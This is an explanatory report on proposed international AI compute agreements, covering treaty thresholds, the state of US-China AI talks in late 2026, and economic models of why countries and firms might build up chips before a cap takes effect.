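# Building up compute before an AI compute agreement is signed

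## What would an AI compute agreement limit, and is one close?

An AI compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty under which governments would limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both that computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. Researchers have written several proposals, and the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk, but the two governments had not announced any limit on compute by early December 2026.

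A government or company that expects a treaty to limit compute may buy chips before the limit takes effect, and the longer the negotiations last, the more it can buy. There has never been a compute treaty, so the arguments for and against expecting this buildup rest on models of bargaining, older treaties and regulations, and the behaviour of chip buyers under export controls.

### Why the proposals aim at chips

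Developers train an AI model by running an algorithm over a large body of data on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips are easier to trace than the algorithm, which is easy to copy, because they are physical, expensive and made by few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore follow new chips from the factory onwards.

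Counting existing chips is harder, but still feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China.

The other reason for aiming at compute is that the size of a training run roughly indicates what the finished model can do. Size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. But better algorithms and data make the models produced by a run of a given size more capable every year, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A fixed FLOP limit in a treaty would therefore permit increasingly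 capable models. Their draft restricts some AI research for this reason, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

### What a treaty could cap

A training cap limits the FLOP that a developer may use to train one model, but not the number of chips. A country with ten times its rival's chips could train ten times as many models at the cap, or finish each one sooner, but it could not lawfully train one above it.

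A chip cap limits the stock of AI chips that a country or company may hold or use. Every chip counts directly toward the cap, and how negotiators set each party's share also matters. A cap on chip production limits only new supply. It tends to favour whoever built first, because existing stocks stay roughly the same and parties that are behind cannot catch up.

Governments could also limit what happens inside data centres. Inspectors might let owners use their chips to run finished models (inference) but not to train models. Owners would keep the hardware but lose part of the use they bought it for.

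Most proposals combine several of these. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would send inspectors into data centres and two would cap chip production. Their comparison has no category for a ceiling on the total number of chips a country may hold. This matters for deciding whether to build early, because a large stock at the right moment could lead most directly to a larger legal allowance under such a ceiling.

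Four of the eight proposals specify thresholds. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Two of the four also limit processing speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which in effect limits how many chips may work together. The figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

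| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed or cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
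| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

An H100-equivalent is a unit that converts different AI chips into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it achieves half of that in practice, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, a training run at the strictest cap in the table, 10²⁴ FLOP, takes about 3,300 chip-weeks. 1,000 H100s would finish it in a little over three weeks. At their 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, those chips would cost some $31 million, which a medium-sized company could easily afford. Developers have already exceeded this cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

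On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take about 33 weeks to reach the loosest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP. But at the top speed that Miotti and colleagues would permit, a run of that size takes more than three years, so if the speed limit applies to the training cluster, it would constrain developers long before the training cap did. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run in under four months.

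The sixteen-chip rule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement works similarly. It prohibits any larger concentration of chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to complete a training run large enough to require monitoring, and about four years to complete one large enough to be banned. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold unnoticed, but could hardly break the ban.

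### Which date an early builder watches

Any treaty capping AI compute has four dates. Governments first announce that they mean to negotiate a cap, then sign a text, which later enters into force, usually after ratification. The fourth date is the baseline, from which negotiators calculate each party's allowance, though they sometimes use a quantity instead of a date. The baseline date can fall at any time, including before the announcement.

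Suppose that a chip cap allows each country 80% of its baseline stock. One country holds a million chips when the parties announce the talks in January 2027 and two million when they sign in January 2029. If the baseline is set at the announcement, its allowance is 800,000 chips, and the million it bought during the talks did not raise that number. If the baseline is set at signature, the allowance is 1.6 million. A buyer in 2027 would usually not know which baseline will apply, since the parties tend to settle such terms late.

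A training cap doesn't need a baseline. The key date is when it enters into force, because a developer can lawfully finish a very large run the day before. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI systems, so a model from such a run might well stay in use. Chips that already exist when a treaty starts are a separate issue, and the detailed terms differ on what happens to them.

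An agreement could be years away. *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of the published proposals, places a US-China deal in 2029, two to three years after December 2026.

### Two countries and a cap

An example with invented numbers shows why a country might hesitate to sign, and why it might build in the meantime. Suppose countries A and B start with equal stocks of chips. A country that observes a cap gives up 3 units of benefit, and the resulting drop in risk is worth 2 units to each country. If both observe the cap, each gains 4 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 1. If only B observes it, B loses 1 while A free rides, gaining 2 from B's restraint and giving up nothing. Each country is tempted to free ride whatever the other does, because it gives up 3 by observing the cap and gets only 2 back. This is why the drafts devote so much space to verification.

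If the talks fail, both countries get 0. This is their outside option, or what each gets without an agreement. Suppose A adds chips during the talks until failure would leave A with 1.5 units and B with −1.5. A would now reject the old terms of 1 unit each, since it gets more without a deal. A deal is still possible because the cap still produces a joint gain of 2 units over no deal, but the countries now add their shares of that gain to 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 0. If they split the gain evenly and can compensate each other, A ends with 2.5 and B with −0.5. B still signs because it would get −1.5 without a deal.

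The example leaves out what A paid for the chips and assumes that B added none of its own. If B builds at the same pace, the two outside options cancel out and both countries have spent money for no bargaining advantage.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but not on compute. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two countries agreed to continue. According to the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House account differed mainly in calling the talks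 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use their AI dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article that draws on CNBC, reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

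Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision an AI system makes (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor it.

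A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, the closest thing to news of a future limit. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain and gave no timetable. He did not present them as a limit on computing capacity, and at the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and said he would not let American companies build them abroad.

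The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the November round of the dialogue for the 27th and that preparations were going ahead within the trade consultations. Whether the delegations met that day remains unconfirmed.

In November the United States imposed new rules to limit Chinese access to advanced semiconductors, and China's commerce ministry called them a violation of what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China still kept the trade truce and extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. The chip rules are in a sense limits on compute, but the United States imposes them on China, and they don't cap American capacity.

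Senior-level relations between the United States and China were fairly warm. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in early December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and was open to bargaining. The two leaders were due to meet again within days. The Korea Times also reports that the two countries' defence officials held talks in November on unsafe encounters and crisis communication. The AI incident channel is a similar arrangement. Such arrangements help each side avoid misreading the other, but they don't require either to own less compute.

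A compute agreement does not look close. None of the commitments the two governments have announced since September includes a FLOP threshold, a number of chips or a ceiling on production. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their draft did not yet exist, and little since then suggests that it does now. That could change quickly, though. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but he announced joint ones two months later.

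### Telling a build-up from ordinary growth

Pre-agreement build-up is the compute capacity that an actor adds because it expects a cap, beyond what it would have added anyway. It is hard to measure because, although chip purchases are at least partly visible, nobody can observe what the same buyer would have done without the prospect of a treaty.

Suppose a country's stock of compute doubles in a year, from 100 units to 200, when the earlier trend pointed to 180. The build-up is the 20 units above trend. If any forecast from 160 to 200 was equally defensible, the build-up could be anywhere from zero to 40 units. AI spending is growing so fast that ranges this wide are normal, so a sizeable build-up could fall within the forecasting error.

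A chip that a company orders to serve customers in 2027 also adds to its country's stock of compute on any later baseline date, whether or not anyone had a treaty in mind. Both governments have reasons to expand compute that are unrelated to a cap. Trump wants the data centres built in the United States. According to TechRadar, Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms are placing few orders for Nvidia's H200 while they try to develop their own chips.

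Purchases that make little commercial sense would be better evidence, such as chips in storage without power, or orders that cluster just before a rumoured baseline date and fall afterwards. Internal documents that mention the treaty would be stronger still. No government has announced a compute cap that buyers could have responded to, so there is not yet a clear starting point from which to measure.

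## Why does postponing a binding agreement raise its cost?

A country that adds chips while treaty talks continue can get a better deal because it would lose less if the talks failed. In the earlier example of countries A and B, only one country built, but if both expect to bargain later, both have a reason to prepare. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2011) analyzes the consequences.

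Beccherle and Tirole wrote about climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions for developed countries only, and it was due to expire in 2012. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 was meant to settle what would follow, but it left binding limits to a later negotiation. Economists already agreed that countries pollute too much while they wait, since each bears only part of the damage it causes. Beccherle and Tirole added that waiting also makes the eventual treaty worse. Countries that know they will bargain later make choices now that commit them to high emissions, and those choices still have effects after everyone has signed. They proved this in a model and did not test it against past negotiations. The model does not include chips, so applying it to compute is an analogy.

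### Two dates and one bargain

The model has two regions, A and B. At date 1 each chooses a policy without consulting the other. A single number, *a*, describes the policy, and a higher *a* means a laxer one, such as weak pollution standards, little investment in clean technology, or a generous supply of future pollution permits. At date 2 the regions negotiate and agree on how much each will emit, *x*, and on a payment from one to the other. Beccherle and Tirole's December 2010 draft lists reasons why governments might fail to agree at date 1, but the model takes the delay as given.

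Each region benefits from its own emissions at date 2 and suffers damage from both regions' emissions. If the talks fail, each region weighs its benefit only against its own damage. Negotiators weigh that benefit against the damage to both regions, so a deal lowers emissions for any given pair of date-1 policies.

The regions share the gain from a deal by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics. Each receives its outside option plus a fixed share of whatever the deal adds. Region A's payoff over both dates is therefore

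W(A) = U₁(a) + N(A) + s × [J − N(A) − N(B)]

U₁(a) is what A gains or spends at date 1. N(A) and N(B) are the two regions' outside options, and J is their joint payoff under a deal. A's share of the gain, *s*, measures its bargaining power, and B's share is 1 − *s*. A gains *s* for each unit by which it lowers B's outside option, and 1 − *s* for each unit by which it raises its own. A region with strong bargaining power therefore gains more from lowering the other side's outside option than from raising its own, and the reverse is true for a weak region.

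The result depends on the assumption that lax emissions controls early on make later pollution more valuable to a country. If a country's utilities build coal-fired power plants today, cutting emissions in ten years will be more expensive. The country will then emit more, with or without a treaty, and the other side knows this. Lax controls at date 1 are therefore a more credible threat than a verbal one at date 2.

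### Why each region is lax before the talks

If the regions could sign at date 1, they would choose the policies with the highest joint payoff, which economists call the first best. When they can sign only at date 2, region A chooses *a* so that

[U₁′(a) + V(x̂)] + (1 − s) × [V(x\*) − V(x̂)] + s × c(B) × dx\*/da = 0

Here x̂ is what A emits under a deal, and x\* is what it emits if the talks fail. V(x) is the date-2 value to A of a slightly laxer date-1 policy, given that it emits *x*, and c(B) is the damage to B from each unit of emissions. The first bracket is zero at the first best. The other two terms are positive, so A chooses a laxer policy than the first best.

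The term with c(B) is the **brinkmanship effect**. If A adopts a laxer early policy, it would emit more if negotiations broke down. The added damage to B worsens B's outside option, and A captures part of that loss in the bargain. The effect is large when A has strong bargaining power, when B is sensitive to pollution, and when A's no-deal emissions respond strongly to its early policy.

The middle term is the **effort substitution effect**. (The May 2010 draft calls it "effort rebalancing", and the body of the December draft calls it "intertemporal substitution".) Part of A's payoff depends on how well it would do without a deal, so A plans partly for that case. Without a deal, A would emit a lot, which would make clean equipment less valuable to it. The effect is strongest for a region with little bargaining power, because it gets hardly more from a treaty than it would without one and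 so plans almost as if no treaty were coming.

Another effect arises when damage is convex, meaning that each additional unit of pollution does more harm than the one before, as seems to be the case for greenhouse gases. If A commits to high emissions, each unit B emits does more harm to B, so B emits less. This **raising rival's cost effect**, like effort substitution, is larger for the weaker bargainer, because B's restraint improves A's outside option.

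All three effects raise emissions after a late agreement above what they would have been after an early one, which is the paper's main result. It needs only the assumption about early laxity and a technical condition that there is a single best early policy, and it holds for any division of bargaining power. To isolate the effect on the treaty, Beccherle and Tirole exclude the pollution that the regions emit while they wait. The full cost of delay would include that pollution too.

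### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two identical sides with equal bargaining power each build capacity *a* at a cost of a². Each then uses an amount *x* for a benefit of (10 + a)x − ½x². Every unit that either side uses costs each side 2.

Without a deal, a side stops when another unit of use brings it 2, its own damage, so x = 8 + a. Under a deal both stop when another unit brings 4, the joint damage, so x = 6 + a. Solving for the best capacity in each case gives:

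| | Capacity built by each side | Use by each side | Payoff of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at date 1 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Agreement at date 2 | 8 | 14 | 34 |
| No agreement | 8 | 16 | 32 |

An early agreement is worth 4 to each side and a late one is worth 2, so the delay halves the gain. The late agreement cuts use from 16 to 14 rather than to 12, because the capacity already exists and using it has become more valuable.

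At a capacity of 6, one more unit costs 12 and is worth 12 under the deal, so two sides that had already signed would stop there. The same unit is worth 14 to a side that still has to bargain, because planning partly for a breakdown adds 1 and the damage the side could threaten to do to the other adds another 1. That side keeps building until its capacity reaches 8.

Neither side can avoid this by holding back alone. The table below gives each side's payoff, with A's first, when they bargain at date 2.

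| | B builds 6 | B builds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A builds 6 | 36, 36 | 32, 38 |
| A builds 8 | 38, 32 | 34, 34 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by building 8, and B loses 4. The same holds for B, so both build 8 and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both sides know they will reach a deal.

In this example the two sides would also build 8 if they never expected to negotiate, so the pre-agreement build-up is zero. By delaying, they lose the restraint they would have shown if they had signed early. An observer who compared their building with the earlier trend would see nothing unusual.

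### When the prospect of talks makes things worse

When a region never expects to negotiate, the effort substitution effect applies in full and the brinkmanship effect is absent. The prospect of talks weakens the first effect and adds the second. Beccherle and Tirole's May 2010 draft shows that these two changes cancel out when the regions are symmetric and their payoffs are quadratic. The example above meets both conditions, and in it one more unit of capacity raises use by one unit with or without a deal.

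Build-up exceeds the level it would reach with no talks if extra capacity would raise the use a region can threaten without a deal by more than the use a treaty would permit. In one such case, from the May draft, each region cleans up part of its equipment at date 1 and part of the remainder at date 2. Under a treaty it cleans up a larger share of the remainder, so an extra dirty plant left over from date 1 adds less pollution than it would without a treaty. Regions that expect late talks therefore clean up less at date 1 than regions that expect none.

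For some costs in this version, even emissions after the treaty are higher than if the regions had never negotiated. Suppose, for example, that each unit of pollution costs each region 0.25, that bargaining power is equal, and that cleaning up a share X of the equipment at date 1 costs 0.115 × X². Under the draft's formulas, regions that hold no talks clean up 95% of their equipment at date 1, and 3.7% still pollutes after date 2. With late talks, they clean up only 88% at date 1, and 5.8% still pollutes after the treaty. Both regions end up worse off than without talks.

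This reversal is unusual, though. With equal regions and these cost functions, it can happen only if each region would have cleaned up more than 80% of its equipment at date 1 without any treaty. Such regions would nearly solve the problem on their own, but the prospect of bargaining gives them a reason to stop short. Nothing in the policies of the United States or China suggests that they would cut compute unilaterally, so for AI, late talks seem very unlikely to be worse than none. In the December draft, Beccherle and Tirole changed the clean-up costs so that an extra dirty plant adds the same pollution with or without a deal. Early investment is then the same whether or not the regions expect to negotiate, and the late treaty reduces pollution.

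Convex damage can also push build-up above the no-talks level, without requiring such extreme behaviour. Suppose that in the worked example each side loses X²/8, where X is the two sides' total use, instead of 2 per unit. Each side then builds about 3.3 units if they sign at once, 5.7 if they never negotiate and 6 if they negotiate late. The threat is worth more because total use would be high after a breakdown, and each further unit does more harm when total use is high. A late treaty is still better than none, with payoffs of 28 rather than 22.5, but an early one gives 33.3.

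So the model gives strong grounds for expecting a late agreement to be worse than an early one, but weaker grounds for expecting the prospect of a treaty to make countries build more than they otherwise would. That prospect increased building by only 6% in the last example and not at all in the one before.

Other theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains that a country that has already invested in renewable energy can accept an emissions limit at lower cost, so it ends up with a smaller allowance. This discourages it from investing, which economists call a hold-up problem. In his model, short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement at all. But Harstad also notes that economists have only two global climate agreements to learn from, Kyoto and Paris, and must rely on theory for much else. The agreement between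 the models is therefore not much evidence about how governments behave, especially since the models share many assumptions.

### Permits sold before the treaty

Beccherle and Tirole apply their model mainly to pollution permits. In a cap-and-trade system, a government issues a limited number of permits, and a firm needs one for every unit it emits. Governments can also sell forward permits, which firms buy at date 1 to cover emissions at date 2.

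In the model, a government that never expects to negotiate sells no permits in advance. Buyers know that once it has their money, it has less reason to protect the permits' value and will issue more, so they offer a low price. Forward sales become attractive when talks are expected but come late. Suppose a permit will be worth €30 under a treaty and €20 without one. Buyers expect the treaty, so they pay €30 now. A government with no bargaining power ends up with what it would have had without a treaty, plus whatever it has already earned from sales. Each permit sold reduces the first amount by only €20, so the government gains €10 per sale at the expense of the future deal.

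A region with all the bargaining power gains nothing from the price difference. It sells permits forward because this commits it to a larger total supply of permits, and so to higher emissions, if the talks fail. The other side would then be worse off without an agreement.

Carbon traders seem to price in the chance of a treaty. Beccherle and Tirole note that the price of European emission permits fell by 21% in 2009, as a good agreement at Copenhagen became less likely, and by 9% immediately after the conference. They accept that the recession may explain some of the fall over the year. It is harder for the recession to explain the drop right after the conference, which suggests that buyers had expected a treaty to make permits scarcer.

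The December draft includes a simple case with linear demand and a government that values domestic emissions at the profit they bring to firms. In this case, emissions after the late treaty are exactly the same as if the regions had never planned to negotiate. The treaty reduces emissions compared with a breakdown in negotiations at date 2, but forward sales have already raised them by the same amount.

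Letting firms bank permits, or save them for a later year, has a similar effect. The Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the US House of Representatives in June 2009, would have fixed the supply of permits for twenty years and allowed banking. Firms that expect a treaty to raise the permit price save permits until emitting another unit today is worth no more than the price they expect later. If a government issues extra permits today, firms therefore save some of them for use after the treaty. Beccherle and Tirole find that delaying negotiation increases banking and leads governments to issue too many permits before the treaty.

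A government could buy back the saved permits or issue fewer new ones, but it has reasons not to offset them fully. Buying them back costs public money, and firms that hold many permits are in a stronger position to lobby over the next allocation.

Beccherle and Tirole therefore advise countries that cannot yet agree on an ambitious treaty to agree at least to limit banking and forward sales. Limiting banking has a drawback, because banking steadies the permit price when the economy or technology changes suddenly. But such limits are much less demanding for governments than a treaty, because governments can leave the final allowances unsettled and only have to stop giving away rights that they would have to honor when setting them.

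### From emissions to chips

When the model is applied to compute, *a* is the chips, data centres and power supplies that a country adds before a treaty, and *x* is the AI computing it does afterwards. The damage is the risk that each country's AI development imposes on both. If the talks fail, each country continues with the hardware it has. Forward permits have no exact counterpart, because no government issues permits for computing. The closest would be a promise that a data centre's owner may keep running its chips whatever a later treaty allows, a form of grandfathering.

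The assumption about early laxity fits hardware fairly well. A country with more chips has more to gain from using them, at least until they become obsolete, so it would lose more by accepting a given limit. The model may even understate the build-up of chips. If owners would run every chip without a treaty but leave some idle under one, an extra chip raises use only when there is no treaty, which meets the condition for countries to build more than they would without talks.

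The assumption fits the danger from finished models less well, because that danger can accumulate. A model trained before the treaty still exists afterwards, and training more models early may leave less reason to train later. Açıkgöz and Benchekroun (2016), in *Anticipated International Environmental Agreements*, raise the same objection for pollutants that build up over time. Early and later emissions of these pollutants typically move in opposite directions, so Açıkgöz and Benchekroun consider Beccherle and Tirole's analysis inapplicable. In their own model, announcing a future agreement can raise or lower emissions before the agreement starts. A chip cap is therefore closer to the Beccherle and Tirole model than a training cap is.

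Chips, like factories, also earn money before any treaty. The model allows for this because U₁(a) can include early income. If each unit of capacity in the worked example earns 10 at date 1, the sides build 16 units under an early agreement and 18 under a late one. The excess is still 2 units, and each side still loses 2 from the delay. But the excess is now an eighth of the early-agreement capacity instead of a third, so it matters less in proportion and is harder to detect.

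That income goes mostly to companies, which have no stake in their country's bargaining position. In the model, by contrast, a government chooses *a* directly. Beccherle and Tirole argue in their May 2010 draft that governments have substantial control over private investment in green technology through tax incentives, subsidies and state-owned firms. Governments could steer data-centre construction by the same means. But if a company adds chips only because customers will pay for them, neither brinkmanship nor effort substitution explains why it buys them. Competition for business can also raise capacity even when no talks are expected. The May draft shows that regions oversupply permits even without negotiations if firms can move to wherever permits are plentiful. Operators can choose where to put many of their data centres, so the two governments may offer them generous terms for reasons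 unrelated to a treaty.

A bigger difficulty is that the regions in the model can always compensate each other in money or permits, so they always reach the deal with the highest joint payoff. Suppose that in the worked example each unit of use costs A only 1 and costs B 3. The best deal requires A to cut its use by 3 units and B to cut by 1. A would lose 3.5 and B would gain 8.5, so B must pay A at least 3.5. If B cannot pay, A refuses, and the two must settle for smaller cuts or no deal. It is hard to imagine the United States or China paying the other in cash to limit AI. They might trade export rules, tariffs or larger chip allowances instead, but a government that sees the other's compute as a threat will hesitate to offer chips. Without compensation, a country that builds up compute to worsen the other's outside option may get nothing in return.

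The raising rival's cost effect may even reverse. In the model, B responds to A's higher emissions by cutting its own. A government that sees AI as a race would more likely respond to its rival's chips by buying more of its own. A's build-up would then worsen A's own outside option, which gives A a reason to hold back. But a country that falls behind in a race suffers more than its share of a common risk, which strengthens brinkmanship. The model has no term for being ahead, so it can't be used to determine which effect would matter more.

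Two regions are a reasonable simplification for a treaty that depends on the United States and China. The drafts differ on what happens with many parties. According to the May version, brinkmanship stays strong for small countries because nearly all the damage they cause falls on others. According to the December version, it should fade as their bargaining power shrinks, unless that damage grows quickly. For smaller countries with AI industries, effort substitution is the safer prediction, meaning they would plan as though no treaty were coming.

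Finally, both regions in the model know that they will negotiate at date 2 and succeed, whereas the United States and China know neither. In the worked example, this doubt would not change how much they build, since capacity is 8 with late talks or with none, but it would lower the value of waiting. If the chance that talks take place is one in four, each side's expected payoff is 32.5, against 36 from signing now. With convex damage, the same doubt would put capacity somewhere between 5.7 and 6. A permanent postponement therefore leaves both sides much worse off than the model's late agreement, and neither side can tell in advance whether a postponement will be permanent.

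## When does an expected cap make actors build more, and when less?

In Beccherle and Tirole's model, governments build to get better terms. But companies own most AI chips, and they care mainly about whether the chips will still earn money under a cap. The prospect of a cap can make a chip worth more or less, depending on what the treaty lets its owner keep.

### The value of one more unit

A simple condition, constructed here for illustration and not taken from the literature, separates the two cases. Suppose a buyer thinks that governments will sign a cap with probability p. After the cap's starting date, a unit of capacity would earn u if there were no cap. Under the cap, the owner may still use a share s of it, and a usable unit earns v. This is its scarcity value, which may be higher than u because customers pay more when a cap holds down the supply of compute. The unit's expected earnings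 are then (1 − p)u + psv instead of u, so expecting the cap changes its value by

p(sv − u)

The buyer has a reason to build more only if sv exceeds u.

Suppose the chance of a treaty is p = 0.3, and a unit of compute is worth u = 40 without a treaty and v = 60 under one if its owner may still use it. If the treaty lets owners keep using everything they have (full grandfathering), the prospect of a cap adds 6 to the expected value of a unit. If they may use none of it, the prospect subtracts 12. The prospect of a cap leaves the expected value unchanged if owners may keep using two thirds of their compute.

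The probability of a cap changes the size of the effect but not its direction. If that probability were 0.03, the same treaty would add 0.6 or subtract 1.2, and few buyers would notice either change. No compute cap has been announced yet, so the effect on chip purchases in 2026 is probably small.

A change in a chip's value also affects only purchases that were close to break-even. Suppose a chip costs 100 and would earn 65 before the cap's starting date and 40 after it, for a profit of 5. A 30% chance of losing all the later earnings turns that into an expected loss of 7, so the buyer drops the order. If the chip would instead earn 90 before that date, the same risk lowers the expected profit from 30 to 18, and the buyer still orders it. A later cap matters less because more of the chip's earnings come before it.

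Scarcity value depends on how much compute the treaty leaves in use. If owners build up beforehand and the treaty lets them keep everything, compute will not be very scarce when the cap starts, which reduces the reward for building up. If the extra building lowers v from 60 to 45, for example, the break-even share rises from two thirds to eight ninths.

Governments also care about the terms of the deal. If b is the value of the better terms that an extra unit wins when a cap is signed, the condition becomes

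p(sv + b − u)

When s is one half, sv is 30, and a government gains from extra capacity only if b is above 10. But b can be negative, because some investments weaken a country's position in the talks.

### Rights based on past holdings

Grandfathering raises s, and it can take two forms with different effects. A treaty might let owners run their existing chips until they wear out, with no right to replace them. Or it might give each party a permanent allowance based on its holdings at the baseline, which would let it replace old chips with new ones indefinitely.

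A permanent allowance is a much stronger reason to build. Suppose the right to run one chip is worth 10 a year. Before discounting, a chip that lasts four more years brings its owner 40, but a right that lasts twenty years brings 200. A buyer could then profit from chips that would otherwise lose money, if they count toward the baseline. The buyer would look for the cheapest hardware that counts, which might well be old stock if inspectors counted chips regardless of their speed.

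### Using a resource before the limit

An oil company can sell each barrel only once, so it sells sooner if it expects climate policy to lower the price of oil in ten years. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox, because a policy meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels can speed up global warming in the meantime. In *The Green Paradox*, Sinn (2015) complains that economists and policymakers long overlooked this possibility. Van der Werf and Di Maria (2012) examine several imperfect policy approaches that might cause the paradox, including announcing a policy in advance.

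The effect is often weaker than the basic argument suggests. *An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015) finds that complications such as extraction costs and limits on how fast producers can pump sometimes strengthen the case for concern but mostly weaken it.

Chips differ from oil because running a chip today does not use up the computing it could do tomorrow, and any hour it stands idle is lost. An owner that already runs its chips around the clock cannot respond to an expected cap by running them more, but it can change what they run. A developer that planned a very large training run for next year might start it now if a training cap would forbid it later.

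Chip production has limits, just as pumping does. If manufacturers already sell every advanced chip they can make, worried buyers will push up the price and compete over who gets the chips, but the world's stock will not grow any faster. One country could still build up its own stock, but that would leave fewer chips for others.

### Equipment that a limit would strand

Stranded capital is equipment that loses its value because a later rule forbids or limits its use. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, model investors who own equipment they cannot convert to another use, such as coal-fired power stations. Because the investors know that the equipment will earn less than other investments at some future date, they stop adding to it before then. With no new equipment being added, the existing equipment earns more than usual for a while, which compensates for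 the later losses.

Baldwin and colleagues give an example that they credit to the economic historian Roger Fouquet. When railways began to compete with stagecoaches in the nineteenth century, coach companies stopped investing in equipment and horses. Their fares rose, and passengers switched even faster to trains.

The model also gives a minimum for how early investment must stop:

years ≥ [ln(d₁ + d₂) − ln d₁] / [ln(1 + e) − ln(1 − δ)]

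Here e is the normal yearly return and δ is the share of the equipment that wears out each year. Before the fall, returns exceed the normal level by at most d₁, and afterwards they fall short of it by at least d₂. If e and δ are both 10% and d₁ equals d₂, investment must stop at least 4 years before the fall. For something as durable as the layout of a city, Baldwin and colleagues set e at 4%, δ at 1% and d₁ at a third of d₂, which raises the minimum to 29 years.

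Chips age quickly, so chip investors would stop investing much later. With a return of 10%, depreciation of 30% and d₁ equal to d₂, the formula gives a minimum of only 2 years. Data-centre buildings and power lines last longer, so investors would be more cautious about them, except where these assets had another use.

In the model, investors may keep building equipment that they fully expect to become stranded, as long as it earns enough first. So a growing stock of equipment doesn't prove that investors doubt the coming rule.

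The green paradox and stranded capital therefore have opposite effects, and Bauer and colleagues compared them in a 2018 study using detailed models of the energy sector. According to Baldwin and colleagues, the green paradox in that study mainly affected oil, while reluctance to build mattered more for coal and generally had a much larger effect. The green paradox was the larger effect in only one scenario, with a very low carbon tax that started after a 40-year delay. According to the UN climate secretariat's article *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*, investors in the models began leaving coal power ten years before carbon pricing started, which cut emissions by 5 to 20%.

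These results depend on strong assumptions. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) lists several, including that governments can commit to a policy years ahead, that the carbon price is the same everywhere and that investors believe the announcement. Under these assumptions, p in the condition above is close to 1 and s is low. A carbon price also doesn't give anyone an allowance for having built a power station, whereas a compute treaty might well reward past building. Chips are more like power stations than oil, so without grandfathering, an expected cap should reduce chip purchases.

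### Investments that weaken a country's hand

Because of the hold-up problem, countries may also avoid making investments that would make a treaty easier to accept. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions on climate targets argued that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewables.

He traces the idea to Buchholz and Konrad's *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology* (1992), which takes it to an extreme. In their model, a country may choose a technology that makes cutting emissions expensive, even when one that makes cuts cheaper is available at no extra cost. This commits the country to cutting little in future, so other countries cut more if there is no treaty, which improves the country's outside option in any talks.

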